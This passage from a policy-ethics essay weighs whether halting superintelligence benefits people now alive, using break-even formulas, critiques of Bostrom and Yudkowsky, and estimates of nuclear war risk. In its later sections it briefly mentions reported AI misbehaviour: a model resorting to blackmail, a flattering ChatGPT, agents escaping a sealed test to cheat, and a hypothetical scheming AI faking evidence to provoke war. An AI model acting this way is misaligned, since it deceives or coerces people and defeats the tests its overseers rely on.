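| 5% | No halt pays | No halt pays | No halt pays |
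| 20% | 13% | No halt pays | No halt pays |
| 50% | 46% | 29% | No halt pays |
| 90% | 89% | 86% | 75% |

A ten-year halt that starts from a risk of 50 per cent has to lower it by a little over four points. That isn't much to ask of ten years of research. A fifty-year halt from the same risk leaves the living worse off even if it removes the danger completely, because more of them would die waiting than a launch would be expected to kill. More generally, no halt can benefit the living as a group unless the present risk is greater than the share of them who would die before it ended. (On Habryka's figures, a fifty-year halt would need a present risk above 86 per cent.)

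Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 95 per cent would gain from a fifty-year halt if it lowered the risk to 87 per cent. Yudkowsky, who is close to certain that launching superintelligence would kill everyone, can justify a very long halt purely for the sake of people alive today. Someone who puts the risk at 20 per cent and believes that superintelligence would cure ageing can't justify such a halt on those grounds.

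On the impersonal view, *s* is the probability that humanity dies out during the halt from some other cause, rather than the share of people who die, since others replace them. If this probability is 1 per cent over fifty years, a fifty-year halt is worthwhile if it lowers a launch risk of 50 per cent by half a percentage point, or a launch risk of 5 per cent by one point. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder 2021) weighs the danger of a launch against other dangers to humanity in this way. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, and warned that selfish people who want to survive should accept even more risk. Sharing safety techniques with them might not help, because they could use the extra safety to launch sooner.

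The inequality also reveals a weakness in Bostrom's model. He assumes that 2.5 per cent of people die each year from the start, or 22 per cent in ten years, which is nearly three times the real share. People have 40 years left on average, but far fewer than one in 40 die each year at first, because most deaths come late. The error greatly overstates how many people would die during a short wait. The table below repeats his simplest calculation with realistic death rates and gives the wait that lets the largest share of people alive today survive. The last column gives the wait that makes humanity as a whole most likely to survive, assuming other dangers have a 0.1 per cent chance of ending it each year. Every case assumes that the risk from AI falls by a tenth each year.

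| Risk of launching now | Best wait for the living, Bostrom's death rate | Best wait for the living, present death rates | Best wait if all future people count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | About 16 years |
| 20% | 8 months | About 8 years | About 29 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | About 15 years | About 38 years |
| 95% | 15.5 years | About 20 years | About 44 years |

Halts of around a decade are much easier to defend for the sake of people alive today than Bostrom's tables suggest, but at this rate of progress, halts of three or four decades are not. If the risk is 95 per cent and falls by only 1 per cent a year, they should wait about 35 years, but only about a fifth of them can then expect to survive.

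### Who among the living would gain

These figures are for the living as one group, but a halt would be much worse for older people than for younger ones. At current worldwide death rates, a five-year-old has roughly a 4 per cent chance of dying in the next thirty years, someone in their early forties about 30 per cent, and someone in their early sixties almost 90 per cent. Suppose a thirty-year halt would remove a 25 per cent risk of extinction. It would lower the share of living people who can expect to survive from 75 to 70 per cent. Yet it would improve the odds for nearly everyone under forty, who make up about three-fifths of the world's people, so it could still win a fair vote.

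Bostrom argues that concern for the worse off is a reason to hurry. The old and the sick have little time to wait, and people whose lives are poor or miserable have less to lose if a launch fails and more to gain if it succeeds. He points out that although poor countries have younger populations, people there have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries.

Bostrom considers the common view that it is a misfortune to die before seventy or so but not much of a benefit to live far beyond it. People who think this should be willing to wait a good deal longer, because they would put young people's ordinary lifespans first and see little benefit in living 1,400 years. He thinks the view confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that now come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients over eighty, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining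 year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people want to go on living, but weak evidence about whether they would risk their grandchildren's lives to live for centuries.

### What advocates of slowing down concede

In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Nate Soares urged people who worry about AI to say what they really believe. The comments included an unusually direct exchange about whether the case for slowing down depends on counting future people. A reader asked Habryka why he thought it so important that extinction is far worse than eight billion deaths. The reader assumed that, given how likely Habryka thought extinction was, eight billion deaths alone would far outweigh the lives AI medicine could save.

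Habryka, who thinks superintelligence would more likely than not kill everyone, didn't find it obvious that a long halt is good for people alive today. If you don't care about future people, he answered, your first priority should be to make the present generation immortal, and building advanced AI is probably the best way to do that. If building it safely took more than fifty years, most people now alive would die first, so a faster route with less than a 50 per cent risk of killing everyone might be better for them. He said he doesn't hold this view himself. If he did, he would still favour some slowing down, but less forcefully, and he would think several of the measures he now supports did more harm than good. He thought it right to be open about which assumptions his position depended on.

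Some of this rests on the exaggerated death rates, which make waiting look worse for people alive today than it is. With realistic rates, a halt of fifteen or twenty years is better for them if the risk of extinction is well above 50 per cent. But Habryka is right that the case for a halt is much weaker without counting future people, and he had no reason to exaggerate this, since he advocates slowing down.

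Another commenter in the exchange, who also worries about an AI takeover, thought that waiting about ten years before building wildly superhuman AI probably made sense even for people now alive. In the meantime, developers could use tightly controlled AI systems, about as capable as the best human experts, to do safety research and perhaps to reduce the number of deaths. The commenter conceded that someone who cared only about the living wouldn't support the much longer halt that MIRI often discusses, but thought that person would still want governments to do far more than they are likely to. The commenter put the chance that the world would come near even this level of caution at about 7 per cent, so in practice people with either moral view have reason to push for more caution.

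Habryka also objected to people who would slow AI down only if each year of delay cut the risk by more than one percentage point. He thought that anyone who applied this rule consistently would probably bring about extinction within a century, since a 1 per cent risk every year comes to more than 60 per cent over a hundred years. The other commenter replied that humanity will face this choice only once and, if it survives, won't have to keep trading safety for longer lives.

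### Does a halt harm the people who die waiting?

Barnett wants AI to advance faster for the sake of people alive today. A commenter on Bostrom's post took the same side, writing that a pause would cause "grave harm to billions of currently living people" by delaying cures, and that the forum's readers avoid this thought because they find it uncomfortable.

Another reader replied that a delayed cure is a benefit people don't get, not a harm done to them. On this view, a scientist who retires a year before finding a cure for cancer doesn't harm you the way a factory that gives you cancer does. The first commenter answered that a government that forbids the research is more like someone who holds a gun to a surgeon's head. That seems a fair description of a treaty backed by military force. Whether or not the delay counts as a harm, people who would have lived will die, and anyone who counts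 only present lives has to include those deaths. They enter the inequality through *s*.

The commenter admitted that his case for speed depends largely on the risk being low. He also complained of being told that a halt would be right even if the risk were small, because so many people might live in the future. That argument does need longtermism, or something close to it. At a risk of 5 per cent, which is about what many AI researchers estimate, no halt of ten years or more is good on balance for people now alive if superintelligence would cure ageing, though a sixteen-year halt is still good on the impersonal view.

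### Whose preferences count

The mathematician Olle Häggström, who counts Bostrom among the biggest influences on his thinking about AI, attacked Bostrom's paper in *Full speed ahead!* (2026). Bostrom had said he was taking a person-affecting view and leaving the impersonal one for later. Häggström calls this a "deniability clause" because it lets Bostrom argue for haste and, when readers object, reply that he was only working out what one moral view implies. Häggström thinks an author is responsible for which calculation he publishes first, since a misaligned superintelligence might arrive before he publishes the second.

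Bostrom sets aside future generations and writes that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, expected readers to ignore these limits and quote the slogan about harbours, and Bostrom agreed that they might. He told Kulveit that he wouldn't defend the person-affecting view as the whole truth about ethics, but that it could be one part of a sensible mixture, so it was worth knowing what it implies. Habryka compared the view to that of a person who doesn't mind killing others to live longer, and thought that earlier generations who followed it would have gambled everything on a faint hope of immortality. Bostrom asked whether his longtermist papers deserved the same condemnation, since they are even further from how governments decide.

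Habryka's stronger complaint is that the abstract and conclusion present surgery as the right comparison without adding that this holds only if nobody but the living counts. He is correct, and someone who read only the abstract would probably take the paper for general advice. But Bostrom's restriction to living people also makes the paper useful in the dispute about longtermism, because it lets us see which demands for a halt depend on future people.

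Häggström and Kulveit also object that Bostrom counts years of good life instead of what people want. Häggström guesses that if you asked ordinary people what chance of dying in 2030 they would accept in order to live to a thousand, most would find the question absurd rather than give a number. A commenter made the same point more mildly, saying that many people, religious and otherwise, find the idea of defeating death repellent. Bostrom's formula can represent such people. Under it, someone who expects superintelligence to make her life a tenth better but not longer should refuse any risk above about 9 per cent, even if the only alternative is never to build it. She loses very little by waiting, so she can support a long halt without considering future generations.

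Häggström also demands consent. Bostrom's heart patient decides for himself whether to have the operation, but a company that launches superintelligence decides for everybody. Häggström wouldn't require all eight billion people to agree, because that would amount to a ban, but he thinks a solid majority should. Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent. Kulveit had raised a similar objection, that the surgery comparison puts a social planner in the patient's place, and Bostrom replied that we can calculate how a choice affects people without settling who should make it. That is true, but the patient's right to refuse is a large part of what makes risky surgery acceptable. Advocates of a halt must also answer the consent objection, because a thirty-year treaty would deny a possible cure to old people who may never have agreed to wait.

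### If medicine could slow ageing first

All the calculations that favour haste assume that only superintelligence can stop people from dying of old age. If medicine could do it instead, *s* would shrink, because fewer people would die during a long halt. In Bostrom's example, if we became confident that ageing would slow by 90 per cent within five years, we could postpone superintelligence for fifty years at a smaller risk of death than people now face in ten. Under the inequality, if better medicine cut the share who die in fifty years from nearly 60 per cent to 20 per cent, a fifty-year halt would benefit people alive today if it lowered a risk of 50 per cent to 37 per cent. Without the better medicine, even removing that risk entirely wouldn't make the halt worthwhile for them.

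Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is. One of his critics found this odd in a paper that models eight scenarios of safety progress in detail. Another commenter, arguing with Habryka, pointed out that the industry spends around $200 billion a year on AI research while the world spends less than $10 billion on the biology of ageing. The commenter proposed swapping the two sums. Habryka guessed that AI would still deliver longer lives sooner, because humanity is bad at turning money into medical progress on demand. Bostrom agrees that progress on ageing has been slow, but he thinks AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, and he sees this as another reason to pause late.

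Advocates of a halt could answer Barnett by also calling for a large research programme on ageing. If the programme worked, older people would have less to lose by waiting.

The assumption that success would end ageing may also be too optimistic. Bostrom assumes that everyone's death rate drops on the day of the launch, although he says elsewhere that new medicines need long trials and more time to spread around the world. One commenter asked why billions of people should expect to get the treatment when governments or billionaires might keep it for themselves. A person who doubts that she would get it should give much less weight to the 1,400 years and to the case for hurrying that rests on them.

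### Caring about one's children

Bostrom acknowledges that people also care about others. An old man might prefer a later launch for the sake of his grandchildren, who have plenty of time to wait, but they might prefer an earlier one for his sake. Bostrom expects these concerns to roughly cancel out.

Deaths during a halt and deaths from a failed launch cancel out only if we add them up one at a time. When a grandmother dies during a halt, her family goes on, but a failed launch kills the whole family. A reader made this point using a footnote in which Bostrom treats the risk of extinction as equivalent to the expected share of the population that dies. By that measure, a launch that was certain to kill 97 per cent of people and give the rest 1,400 years would be no worse than one with a 97 per cent chance of killing everybody. Most people would call the first an atrocity, but anyone who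 cares even slightly whether humanity continues should think the second is worse, because survivors of the first can have children. Bostrom answered that setting out to kill people differs from allowing a technology to develop, and that some people object to outcomes in which a few win everything. Neither reply explains why a parent should be indifferent between losing some of her family and losing all of it.

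The result also changes for someone who wants the children born during the halt to exist and counts it as a loss if a failed launch prevents their birth. About 130 million babies are born each year, and the number is likely to fall slowly, so a little over six billion will be born in the next fifty years. Adding them to the people now alive lowers the share who die of ordinary causes during a fifty-year halt from nearly 60 per cent to about 35 per cent. A halt that removed a 50 per cent risk would then be worthwhile. This calculation adds only two generations and ignores the trillions of people who might follow them.

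Another reader reran Bostrom's simplest model to see how much concern for the future would change its results. He supposed that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, purely selfish people do best to wait 8 months, which gives them a life expectancy of 1,120 years. People who accept 1,008 years instead can wait 11 years, by which time the risk is about 6 per cent. Giving up a tenth delayed every launch date in Bostrom's first table by at least four years, and many by ten or twenty. Giving up half made every wait at least 28 years, but people could still expect to live for centuries if the risk started at 50 per cent or less.

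## The critics' evidence, and the willingness to risk war

Oliver Habryka says he would favour slowing AI less if he cared only about people now alive. Critics suspect that the same is true of most people who fear extinction by AI, but that few will admit it. Their best evidence is a remark Yudkowsky made about nuclear war. It is much harder to explain away than anything in his published calls for a treaty.

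### A worry from 2021

Émile Torres, a philosopher, promoted longtermism for about a decade before becoming a fierce critic of it. In a 2021 essay for the magazine *Aeon*, Torres argued that the view could be profoundly dangerous. If people believe in a future of almost unlimited value and decide what is right by adding up benefits and harms, they can justify nearly any sacrifice that makes that future more likely.

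The numbers behind this worry come from Bostrom's 2013 paper. On his estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives, cutting existential risk by even one ten-thousandth of a percentage point is worth more lives than there are people now alive. Torres concludes that anyone who took this literally would choose that tiny cut over saving billions of actual people. Bostrom's paper calls the principle of minimising existential risk a rule of thumb and accepts that there are other moral ends. But he has also described existential risk as the one kind of catastrophe that "must be avoided at any cost".

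In 2021, Torres knew of nobody in the movement who was calling for violence or mass sacrifice. Two years later, in Truthdig's *Before It's Too Late, Buddy*, Torres wrote that the worry was no longer hypothetical. Yudkowsky had just proposed in TIME that states enforce a ban on large training runs with airstrikes, at some risk of nuclear war. Three days after the TIME article came out, someone asked him on social media how many people "are allowed to die to prevent AGI". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the things people can.) He answered that there should be enough survivors, in close contact and with a sustainable food supply, to form "a viable reproductive population, with room to spare". As long as that was true, he wrote, "there's still a chance of reaching the stars someday".

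Torres notes that a viable population might be as small as 150 people, or 40,000 on more cautious estimates. Torres subtracts 40,000 from the world's population and accuses Yudkowsky of arguing that more than eight billion people could be allowed to die for the sake of settling space. Yudkowsky, who made the most drastic proposal, had given the kind of reason that Torres warned about.

### Shared origins and shared money

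Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru have since widened the charge. Their 2024 article in *First Monday* uses the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping outlooks: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four are, roughly, hopes of improving human beings through technology, creating superhuman intelligence and spreading into space. Rationalism here means the community Yudkowsky founded to help people reason better. Gebru and Torres think people in the TESCREAL movement use the threat of extinction to justify expensive or harmful projects. Their article's title also includes a charge of eugenics, which the Center for Genetics and Society's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* repeats against Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Vilaça's *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good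 Arguments* (2026), published in a bioethics journal, replies to Torres.

AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates the effects of automated systems on people, makes a more careful case in its position paper *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025). It accepts that long-term risks deserve attention and that future people matter. But it objects to multiplying even a 1 per cent chance of extinction by virtually endless generations, because the result outweighs any harm that falls only on people alive now, such as a violation of their rights. It also points out that Open Philanthropy has put $336 million into research on aligning AI with human goals, and that one of its fellowships placed an adviser with Martin Heinrich, who became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy.

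The critics are right that longtermist writing brought many researchers into the field, as people inside the movement say themselves. But these shared origins don't explain why anyone wants a halt, because they also produced people who want the opposite. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a reply to Torres in the magazine *Asterisk*, Ozy Brennan points out that Gebru and Torres count the investor Marc Andreessen as a TESCREAList alongside Yudkowsky. Andreessen thinks people who delay AI are responsible for deaths it could prevent among the sick and the hungry. Both men believe that AI will transform the world and that minds descended from ours should spread among the stars. Yet only Yudkowsky wants a ban, so the difference must come from something else, most obviously his belief that superintelligence would kill everyone.

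Torres is an even better counterexample. According to Brennan, Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, and in 2021 proposed slowing or halting technological innovation in general. A person can therefore consider longtermism dangerous and still want a longer halt than MIRI does. Brennan does not see how Torres could enforce a moratorium without threatening military force.

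The funding is evidence of influence, but mostly over the mildest measure in dispute, more spending on safety. OpenAI also pays for alignment research while building more capable systems. Loi and colleagues have a good argument that this research crowds out work on present harms, but it concerns how funders and legislators set priorities. A ban on superintelligence wouldn't compete for the same grants as work to protect workers or voters, and some signatories who want a ban gave the protection of workers or voters as their reason.

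AlgorithmWatch also complains that people on every side treat superintelligence as inevitable, so citizens get to discuss how to live with it but never whether to build it. A footnote cites Yudkowsky's TIME article as a pessimistic example, which is odd because he wrote it to persuade governments not to build superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute's demand for "strong public buy-in" would also give citizens the say that AlgorithmWatch wants them to have.

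The 1 per cent example doesn't depend on future generations either. A 1 per cent chance that AI will kill everyone alive amounts to 82 million expected deaths, more than now occur from all causes each year. Someone who gave no weight to future generations would still think this a very serious risk. She might oppose a halt of several decades, because a risk that low doesn't justify one for people now alive if superintelligence could cure ageing. But she would have every reason to want stricter control of AI companies.

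### The lunatic in Germany

Torres first became worried in 2018, after reading *Here Be Dragons* by Olle Häggström. In it, Häggström imagines the CIA telling the American president that an unidentified lunatic somewhere in Germany is working on a doomsday weapon and has a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out humanity. He fears that a president who accepted Bostrom's argument might kill everyone in Germany with nuclear weapons. Häggström later attacked Bostrom from the other side, for arguing in favour of haste.

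The attack would kill Germany's roughly 84 million people. If 10¹⁶ future lives are at stake, removing the lunatic's one-in-a-million risk of causing extinction saves ten billion lives on average, so the president attacks. If only people now alive count, it saves about 8,200, and the attack would kill about ten thousand times as many people as it saved. The case for attacking also depends on Bostrom's optimism about later centuries. If humanity faces a 20 per cent risk of extinction in every century, as in Thorstad's example, we can expect only 40 billion future lives, and removing the lunatic saves 40,000 on average.

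At the odds given in this example, longtermist arithmetic supports an attack that concern for living people would not. If the lunatic had a 2 per cent chance of killing everyone, however, stopping him would save 164 million living people on average, about twice the population of Germany, and a president who only added up present lives would attack too. Most people would still find this monstrous. Much of what disturbs us in the example is the willingness to add up lives with no limit on what one may do to innocent people, and that willingness doesn't depend on caring about the future.

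Torres finds Yudkowsky's proposal "eerily similar" to the attack on Germany. But Yudkowsky thinks the danger is close to certain, while Häggström's lunatic has one chance in a million. The targets also differ. Yudkowsky wants conventional strikes on particular data centres after warnings have failed, and mass deaths would follow only if the other side retaliated with nuclear weapons. Torres doubts that this matters if the result is a nuclear war anyway, so we need to know how large a risk of war the danger from AI could justify.

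### How much risk of war a treaty could justify

This question concerns only states. Torres also fears violence by individuals and cites leaked minutes of an AI safety workshop in Berkeley in late 2022, where someone proposed killing AI researchers, perhaps as a joke. Yudkowsky rejects such violence in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), which he wrote after a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house. He argues that, morality aside, it couldn't work because other researchers and companies would carry on with the same chips. In his view, only a ban that applies everywhere could prevent extinction, and only states can enforce one.

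Suppose enforcing a treaty lowers the risk that AI kills everyone by *d* and causes a nuclear war with probability *q*. Climate modellers have estimated that famine after an all-out war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, so let the war kill 5.5 billion of the world's 8.2 billion. On average, the treaty then saves 8.2 × *d* billion people now alive and kills 5.5 × *q* billion. It is good for them as a group as long as

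*q* < 1.5 × *d*.

For someone who counts everyone who might ever live, the 5.5 billion deaths matter little compared with the trillions of possible lives. She considers only whether the war would end humanity, by killing everyone or by leaving too few people to recover. If a fraction *e* of such wars would end humanity, she favours the treaty as long as *q* is below *d* divided by *e*. The table shows the highest acceptable chance of war under each way of counting.

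| Cut in extinction risk from AI | People now alive | Humanity's survival, if one such war in ten ends it | Humanity's survival, if one such war in a hundred ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1.5% | 10% | Any |
| 5 points | 7.5% | 50% | Any |
| 10 points | 15% | Any | Any |
| 25 points | 37% | Any | Any |
| 50 points | 75% | Any | Any |
| 70 points | Any | Any | Any |

"Any" means that the calculation favours the treaty even if war is certain. For a longtermist who is confident that a nuclear war would leave survivors, this holds if the treaty cuts extinction risk by a single percentage point. Someone who counts only the living needs a cut of about 67 points, and Yudkowsky expects well over that if he thinks a treaty would work. If superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone and enforcement would almost certainly prevent it, even a war that killed two-thirds of humanity would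 leave billions more people alive than doing nothing. His TIME article can therefore justify a grave risk of war without counting future generations.

The simple rule leaves out the people who would die of ordinary causes during the halt, while waiting for cures. It also counts everyone killed in the war as a life lost, although some of them would have died later in a failed launch. Both can be built into the break-even test for halts. With the same symbols as before, a halt is good for people now alive only if

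(1 − *s*)(1 − *p*₁)(1 − 0.67 × *q*) > 1 − *p*₀.

If a thirty-year halt lowers the risk from 50 to 20 per cent, and 30 per cent of people die during it, the simple rule would accept up to a 45 per cent chance of war. The rule that counts those deaths would accept only 16 per cent. For a ten-year halt that lowers the risk from 20 to 10 per cent, the limits are 15 per cent under the simple rule and 5 per cent under the other. But a thirty-year halt that lowers the risk from 90 to 50 per cent is narrowly worthwhile even if war is certain, because so few people would survive an immediate launch.

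States would have to keep enforcing the treaty for as long as it lasted, so *q* builds up over the years. If the treaty cuts the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, the simple rule allows a 15 per cent chance of war, or about half a percentage point a year for thirty years. A 2008 survey of people who study global catastrophes implies that the yearly risk of a nuclear war that kills at least a million people is already about 0.4 per cent. Most of those wars would be far smaller than the one in the calculation. Even so, someone who expects a ten-point cut could accept a good deal of extra danger for the sake of people now alive. If she expects a cut of one point, her limit is about a twentieth of a percentage point a year, and a single crisis with a nuclear power might use up the whole thirty years' allowance.

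### Would threats work?

Enforcement could also raise *q* without achieving any *d*. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum reversed Yudkowsky's proposal, supposing that China ordered the United States to dismantle OpenAI within six months or face airstrikes on Silicon Valley. He put the chance of the Americans complying at less than 1 per cent. In his view, they would expect a bluff, fear further ultimatums if they gave in, and probably speed up their own research and hide their data centres. China would then have to back down or bomb, and the danger from AI would be at least as great as before. A scheming AI might even provoke such a war with false evidence of a secret data centre.

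The critic admitted that the proposal might make sense for someone who, like Yudkowsky, puts the chance of catastrophe near 100 per cent. But his example leaves out the treaty. Yudkowsky wants the United States and China to agree first and face any holdout together, and a smaller country would find it much harder to defy both. The example is still a fair objection if one of the great powers refuses to sign.

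In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky answers with the example of North Korea, which has about 50 nuclear weapons. If it stole chips and built an unmonitored data centre, he would want the great powers to warn it that they will destroy the site with conventional weapons "out of terror for our lives and the lives of our children". He doesn't expect North Korea to retaliate, and he doesn't think fear of retaliation should stop the great powers. He also thinks plain warnings make war less likely. Some historians believe Hitler invaded Poland partly because he took Britain's polite diplomatic messages for weakness.

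Brennan goes further, claiming that Yudkowsky reasons as policymakers have since 1945. Supplying weapons to Ukraine might raise the risk that Russia uses nuclear weapons, but few people conclude that NATO should have let the invasion succeed. That is a good reply to anyone who thinks accepting any risk of nuclear war is fanatical. The comparison is less convincing about who would be attacked, because helping a country that is under attack differs from bombing one that has attacked nobody and never signed the treaty. Yudkowsky conceded this difference when he called the idea extraordinary.

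These calculations don't show whether states may kill people in a country that refused to sign, or expose bystanders elsewhere to retaliation. Many people think it is worse to start a war than to fail to prevent the same number of deaths, and they would set a lower limit on *q* than the one in the table. That objection applies equally whether one counts the living or the unborn.

### The survivors remark

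Yudkowsky's remark about survivors fits much less well with a concern for people now alive. He deleted it, and according to a critic who quoted it on a discussion forum, he worried that some people would read it as a call for a nuclear first strike. The critic had seen no evidence that he wanted one, but thought it fair to infer that he would accept nuclear devastation to prevent AGI. Yudkowsky doesn't mention the remark in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, where he calls the taboo on first use of nuclear weapons one of the great triumphs since the Second World War.

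Torres treats the remark as a proposal, but Yudkowsky was answering a question about the most deaths that could be tolerated. He thinks that otherwise everyone will die. If that were certain, a war that prevented it and left 40,000 people alive would be better for people now living than no war, because some of them would survive.

But this works only if AI is literally certain to kill everyone. If the chance is 99 per cent, the expected number of survivors is 82 million, and a war that left fewer would be worse for people now alive. A war that left a million survivors would be better for them only if that chance were above about 99.99 per cent, and one that left 40,000 only if it were above 99.9995 per cent. Hardly anyone could honestly be that sure of a prediction about a technology that doesn't exist yet.

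Yudkowsky's choice of a viable breeding population as the threshold is even more informative. Someone who cares about people now alive would compare the number who die in the war with the number who would otherwise die. To her, 10,000 more survivors would matter as much above the threshold as below it, so she would have no reason to set it there. The threshold makes sense if humanity has to survive, and the reason he gave was a chance of reaching the stars.

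So Torres is right that Yudkowsky's concern extends well beyond people now alive, and that in his answer it outweighed the lives of nearly all of them. An American commenter on LessWrong would similarly support bombing an American data centre even if it caused many deaths, on the grounds that the country's AI researchers threaten "the human project" more than Russia does. Neither of them needs to be adding up trillions of future lives. They might value the continuation of humanity as something precious in itself, as Frick does, and still accept a great many deaths to secure it.

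The remark is weaker evidence about his case for a treaty. Given his probabilities, people now alive would have reason to accept the risks he proposed in TIME even if nobody were ever born again. Concern for the long-term future would change his recommendation only if the war were much worse than the one in the table, or if he became much less certain about AI. It might then lead him to accept risks that would be terrible for the living, and anyone asked to support such a treaty is entitled to know that. MIRI's draft treaty contains no such threshold, and it limits the use of force in ways that someone protecting the living would want.

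### Is it Pascal's wager?

One reviewer of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* called its whole outlook a form of Pascal's wager and protested that people alive today matter. Pascal argued that we should bet on God's existence even if it is improbable, because an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss. Philosophers distrust this kind of argument because a large enough reward can justify a bet however small the chance of winning. A stranger could then talk you into anything by promising enough, a problem they call Pascal's mugging.

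We can test whether an argument is a Pascal's wager by counting only people alive today and lowering the probability of extinction. At a 10 per cent risk, the expected number of deaths is 820 million, which is serious without any appeal to an infinite prize. At one in a million, it is 8,200. At one in a billion, it is eight, and no government would risk a war over that. Yudkowsky's argument fails when the probability is low enough, as a sensible argument about danger should. It would be Pascal's wager only if he still demanded the treaty at one in a billion.

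Brennan makes the same reply to Torres. People who worry about AI generally expect it to become dangerous within decades, and hardly any have reorganised their lives around a one-in-a-billion chance. Philosophers in the movement discuss Pascal's mugging, but usually as a paradox to escape. Brennan concedes that they have no principled place to stop. They speak of "getting off the crazy train" when an argument leads somewhere appalling, but each gets off at a different point and is uncomfortable explaining why. Torres can reasonably find this alarming, since it means that only common sense, not the theory, keeps them from attacking Germany.

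Some arguments for a halt do rest on longtermism. One is that even a one-in-a-thousand risk of extinction justifies decades without more capable AI, because so many people might live later. People who favour acceleration report hearing this argument, and a halt at that level of risk would be bad for people alive today.

Loi and colleagues object that the probabilities are falsely precise. A coin's chance of landing heads comes from repeated trials, but the chance that superintelligence will kill us comes from asking experts what they think. They are right that nobody should treat these estimates as precise. But governments have to judge the likelihood of nuclear war without repeated trials too. Rejecting the advocates' numbers doesn't show that the risk is low, so a critic who wants to show that the danger doesn't justify a halt has to give reasons for thinking it small.

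Brennan thinks this is the real dispute. Toby Ord put the chance that climate change causes extinction at about one in a thousand. Brennan suggests that longtermists with nothing worse to fear should seriously consider a temporary ban on aeroplanes, whereas other people should perhaps do only a little more than they do now. Longtermists don't campaign against flying because they think AI and engineered diseases are more dangerous. Torres disagrees with them about that, and arguments about the value of future people won't settle that disagreement.

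### Critics who attack the probability

Other opponents of a ban ignore longtermism and dispute the prediction of extinction itself. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, argue that Yudkowsky and Soares's book contains almost no evidence. They have a stake in the answer, since they founded Mechanize, an AI company, and begin by noting that their critics accuse them of destroying the world. But their arguments, like Yudkowsky's, don't depend on the motives behind them.

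Yudkowsky and Soares think that AI systems trained by present methods will end up with strange goals of their own. They compare training to evolution, which selected people for having children and produced people who like ice cream. Barnett and colleagues think this is a poor comparison. Natural selection can change only the genome, which holds very little of what a brain learns, whereas developers adjust every connection in an artificial network directly. They think training is more like bringing up a child, who will very probably condemn lending money at interest if raised where everyone else does.

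Barnett and colleagues also reject the claim that engineers will get only one try. Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish the time before an AI could kill us, when we can still correct it, from the time after, when a mistake would be fatal. Barnett and colleagues expect a long period in between, when AI systems will be as hard to shut down as Microsoft but, like Microsoft, unable to conquer the world, and developers can find and fix faults. They point out that models became far more obedient between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, saw what went wrong and corrected it.

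Yudkowsky and Soares list real cases of misbehaviour, including a model that resorted to blackmail and a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users. Barnett and colleagues answer that these are rare human vices, so they are evidence that AI systems resemble us. One reader replied that this is not much comfort, since a superintelligent human might be just as dangerous, for ordinary selfish reasons. Another reader thought it silly to demand observations of behaviour that would appear only in far more capable systems.

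Eight months after the essay appeared, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a sealed test to cheat on it. Barnett and colleagues had called this kind of cheating a plausible risk, and the company discovered it and could respond. But the incident also suggests that fixing faults after release will get more expensive as the systems improve, and that developers may have less time to do so than the essay assumes.

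This dispute matters more to the demand for a treaty than the dispute about longtermism does. If Barnett and colleagues are right that the risk is at most 1 per cent, a treaty that eliminated it would benefit people now alive only if its chance of causing a nuclear war were below 1.5 per cent. A halt would also delay new medicines, and the resulting deaths would lower that limit, probably to zero if the halt were long. Advocates who accepted this and still wanted the treaty would have to appeal to people who might live later, and Torres's description would fit them.

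## Surveys and experiments: who supports halts, and why people think extinction is bad

If calls for a halt rest on longtermism, longtermists should support a halt more often than other people who think extinction is equally likely. Testing this would require asking the same people how much weight they give to future generations, how likely they think AI is to kill everyone, and whether they want a halt. Researchers have asked each of these questions, but even the surveys that come closest to this test left out at least one.

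### Researchers and effective altruists

In 2024, AE Studio, a company that does its own alignment research, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers and about 250 effective altruists who work on other things. It recruited nearly all of them through posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and gave $40 to charity for each eligible reply. More than 60 per cent of the alignment researchers said they supported "pausing or dramatically slowing AI development". This wording covers both a halt and a slowdown and sets no length, so we can't tell how many want a halt of decades. Researchers who answer surveys on those forums may also worry more about AI than colleagues who don't.

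The figures on longtermism come from the other group, the effective altruists. About 25 per cent of them agreed that longtermist causes should be the movement's main focus, and about 45 per cent disagreed. Respondents had expected more than 40 per cent of their fellow members to agree.

AE Studio also tried to predict the alignment researchers' opinions from questionnaires about personality and moral values. The strongest predictor of support for a pause was how much a researcher values liberty. AE Studio didn't include longtermist belief among the traits it used. The closest measure was a test of patience about money, on which more than 70 per cent of the two groups combined scored as very patient, but someone can be patient about money without caring about people in the distant future.

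In the comments on *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, David Moss of Rethink Priorities disputed the picture of lukewarm longtermism. Rethink Priorities runs the larger EA Survey, which asks members of the movement whether they agree that, for anyone trying to do good, nothing matters more than how our actions affect the distant future. More people agreed than disagreed, but Moss described two camps rather than general mild enthusiasm, with clear differences between more and less engaged members. The most engaged also gave AI risk a higher priority. AE Studio replied that its own respondents were highly engaged too and that their answers formed a single broad hump.

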